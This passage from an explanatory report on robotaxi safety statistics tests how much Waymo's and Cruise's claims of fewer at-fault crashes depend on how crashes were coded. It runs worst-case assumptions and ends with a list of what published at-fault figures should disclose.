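| Of these, driverless Cruise | 41 | 6 | 3 | 14.6% to 22.0% |

Cruise's share looks higher than Waymo's, but the two ranges overlap slightly even before allowing for chance.

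These ranges cover only the answers the coders were unsure about. Mistakes among the confident answers could matter more, because there are so many confident answers. If 5% of the 657 "no" answers were wrong, that would add about 33 crashes and raise the upper figure from 10.5% to 14.9%. The companies wrote the narratives, so an error rate of that size is quite possible.

### Assuming the worst

Readers who don't trust the coding at all can still test an at-fault comparison by assuming that the fleet was at fault in every crash it had, which is the highest possible count. For Waymo, this means attributing all 64 crashes to its cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. If human drivers were at fault in 60% of their crashes, as assumed earlier, their at-fault rate was 2.44 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 47% lower. Allowing for chance in the number of crashes gives a range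 of roughly 33% to 58% lower.

The conclusion that Waymo's cars are at fault less often therefore doesn't depend on who coded the crashes. It would reverse only if human drivers were at fault in less than about 32% of their crashes, well below the 54% estimated earlier. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the coding, since the researchers' own answers imply a reduction of 92% to 96%.

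The same test gives very different results for two older claims:

| | All crashes, compared with human drivers | At-fault crashes, as coded | At-fault crashes, if every crash was the fleet's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer | 92% to 96% fewer | 47% fewer |
| Cruise, first million driverless miles | 65% fewer | 94% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Google and Waymo test cars, to 2016 | 30% more | None | More than twice as many |

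The Cruise row uses the company's assumption that human drivers are the primary contributor in half of their crashes, and the other two rows use 60%. The early test cars' perfect at-fault record depended entirely on the coding.

Waymo's result also weakens when the test is applied to a single city or combined with another possible error. In San Francisco, Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles, compared with an assumed 1.44 at-fault crashes for human drivers, so its rate is 8% higher in the worst case. For Waymo's at-fault rate to exceed the human rate, its cars would have to have been at fault in at least 24 of their 25 crashes there, which is very unlikely. If the researchers also wrongly excluded some Waymo crashes as too minor for a police report, and the true number was a quarter higher, the worst-case reduction across all four cities would fall from 47% to about 34%.

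### What a published figure should state

Readers can repeat these tests only if whoever publishes an at-fault figure also provides:

- the total number of incidents, whoever was responsible, and the miles or other exposure
- the rule for deciding responsibility, who applied it and what evidence they had
- the number of "yes", "maybe", "no" and unknown answers
- how often independent coders agreed before discussing the cases, and whether they knew which company was involved
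- the share attributed to human drivers, and whether it comes from the same rule or an assumption
- a list of the incidents with all the contributing factors, so that others can recode them
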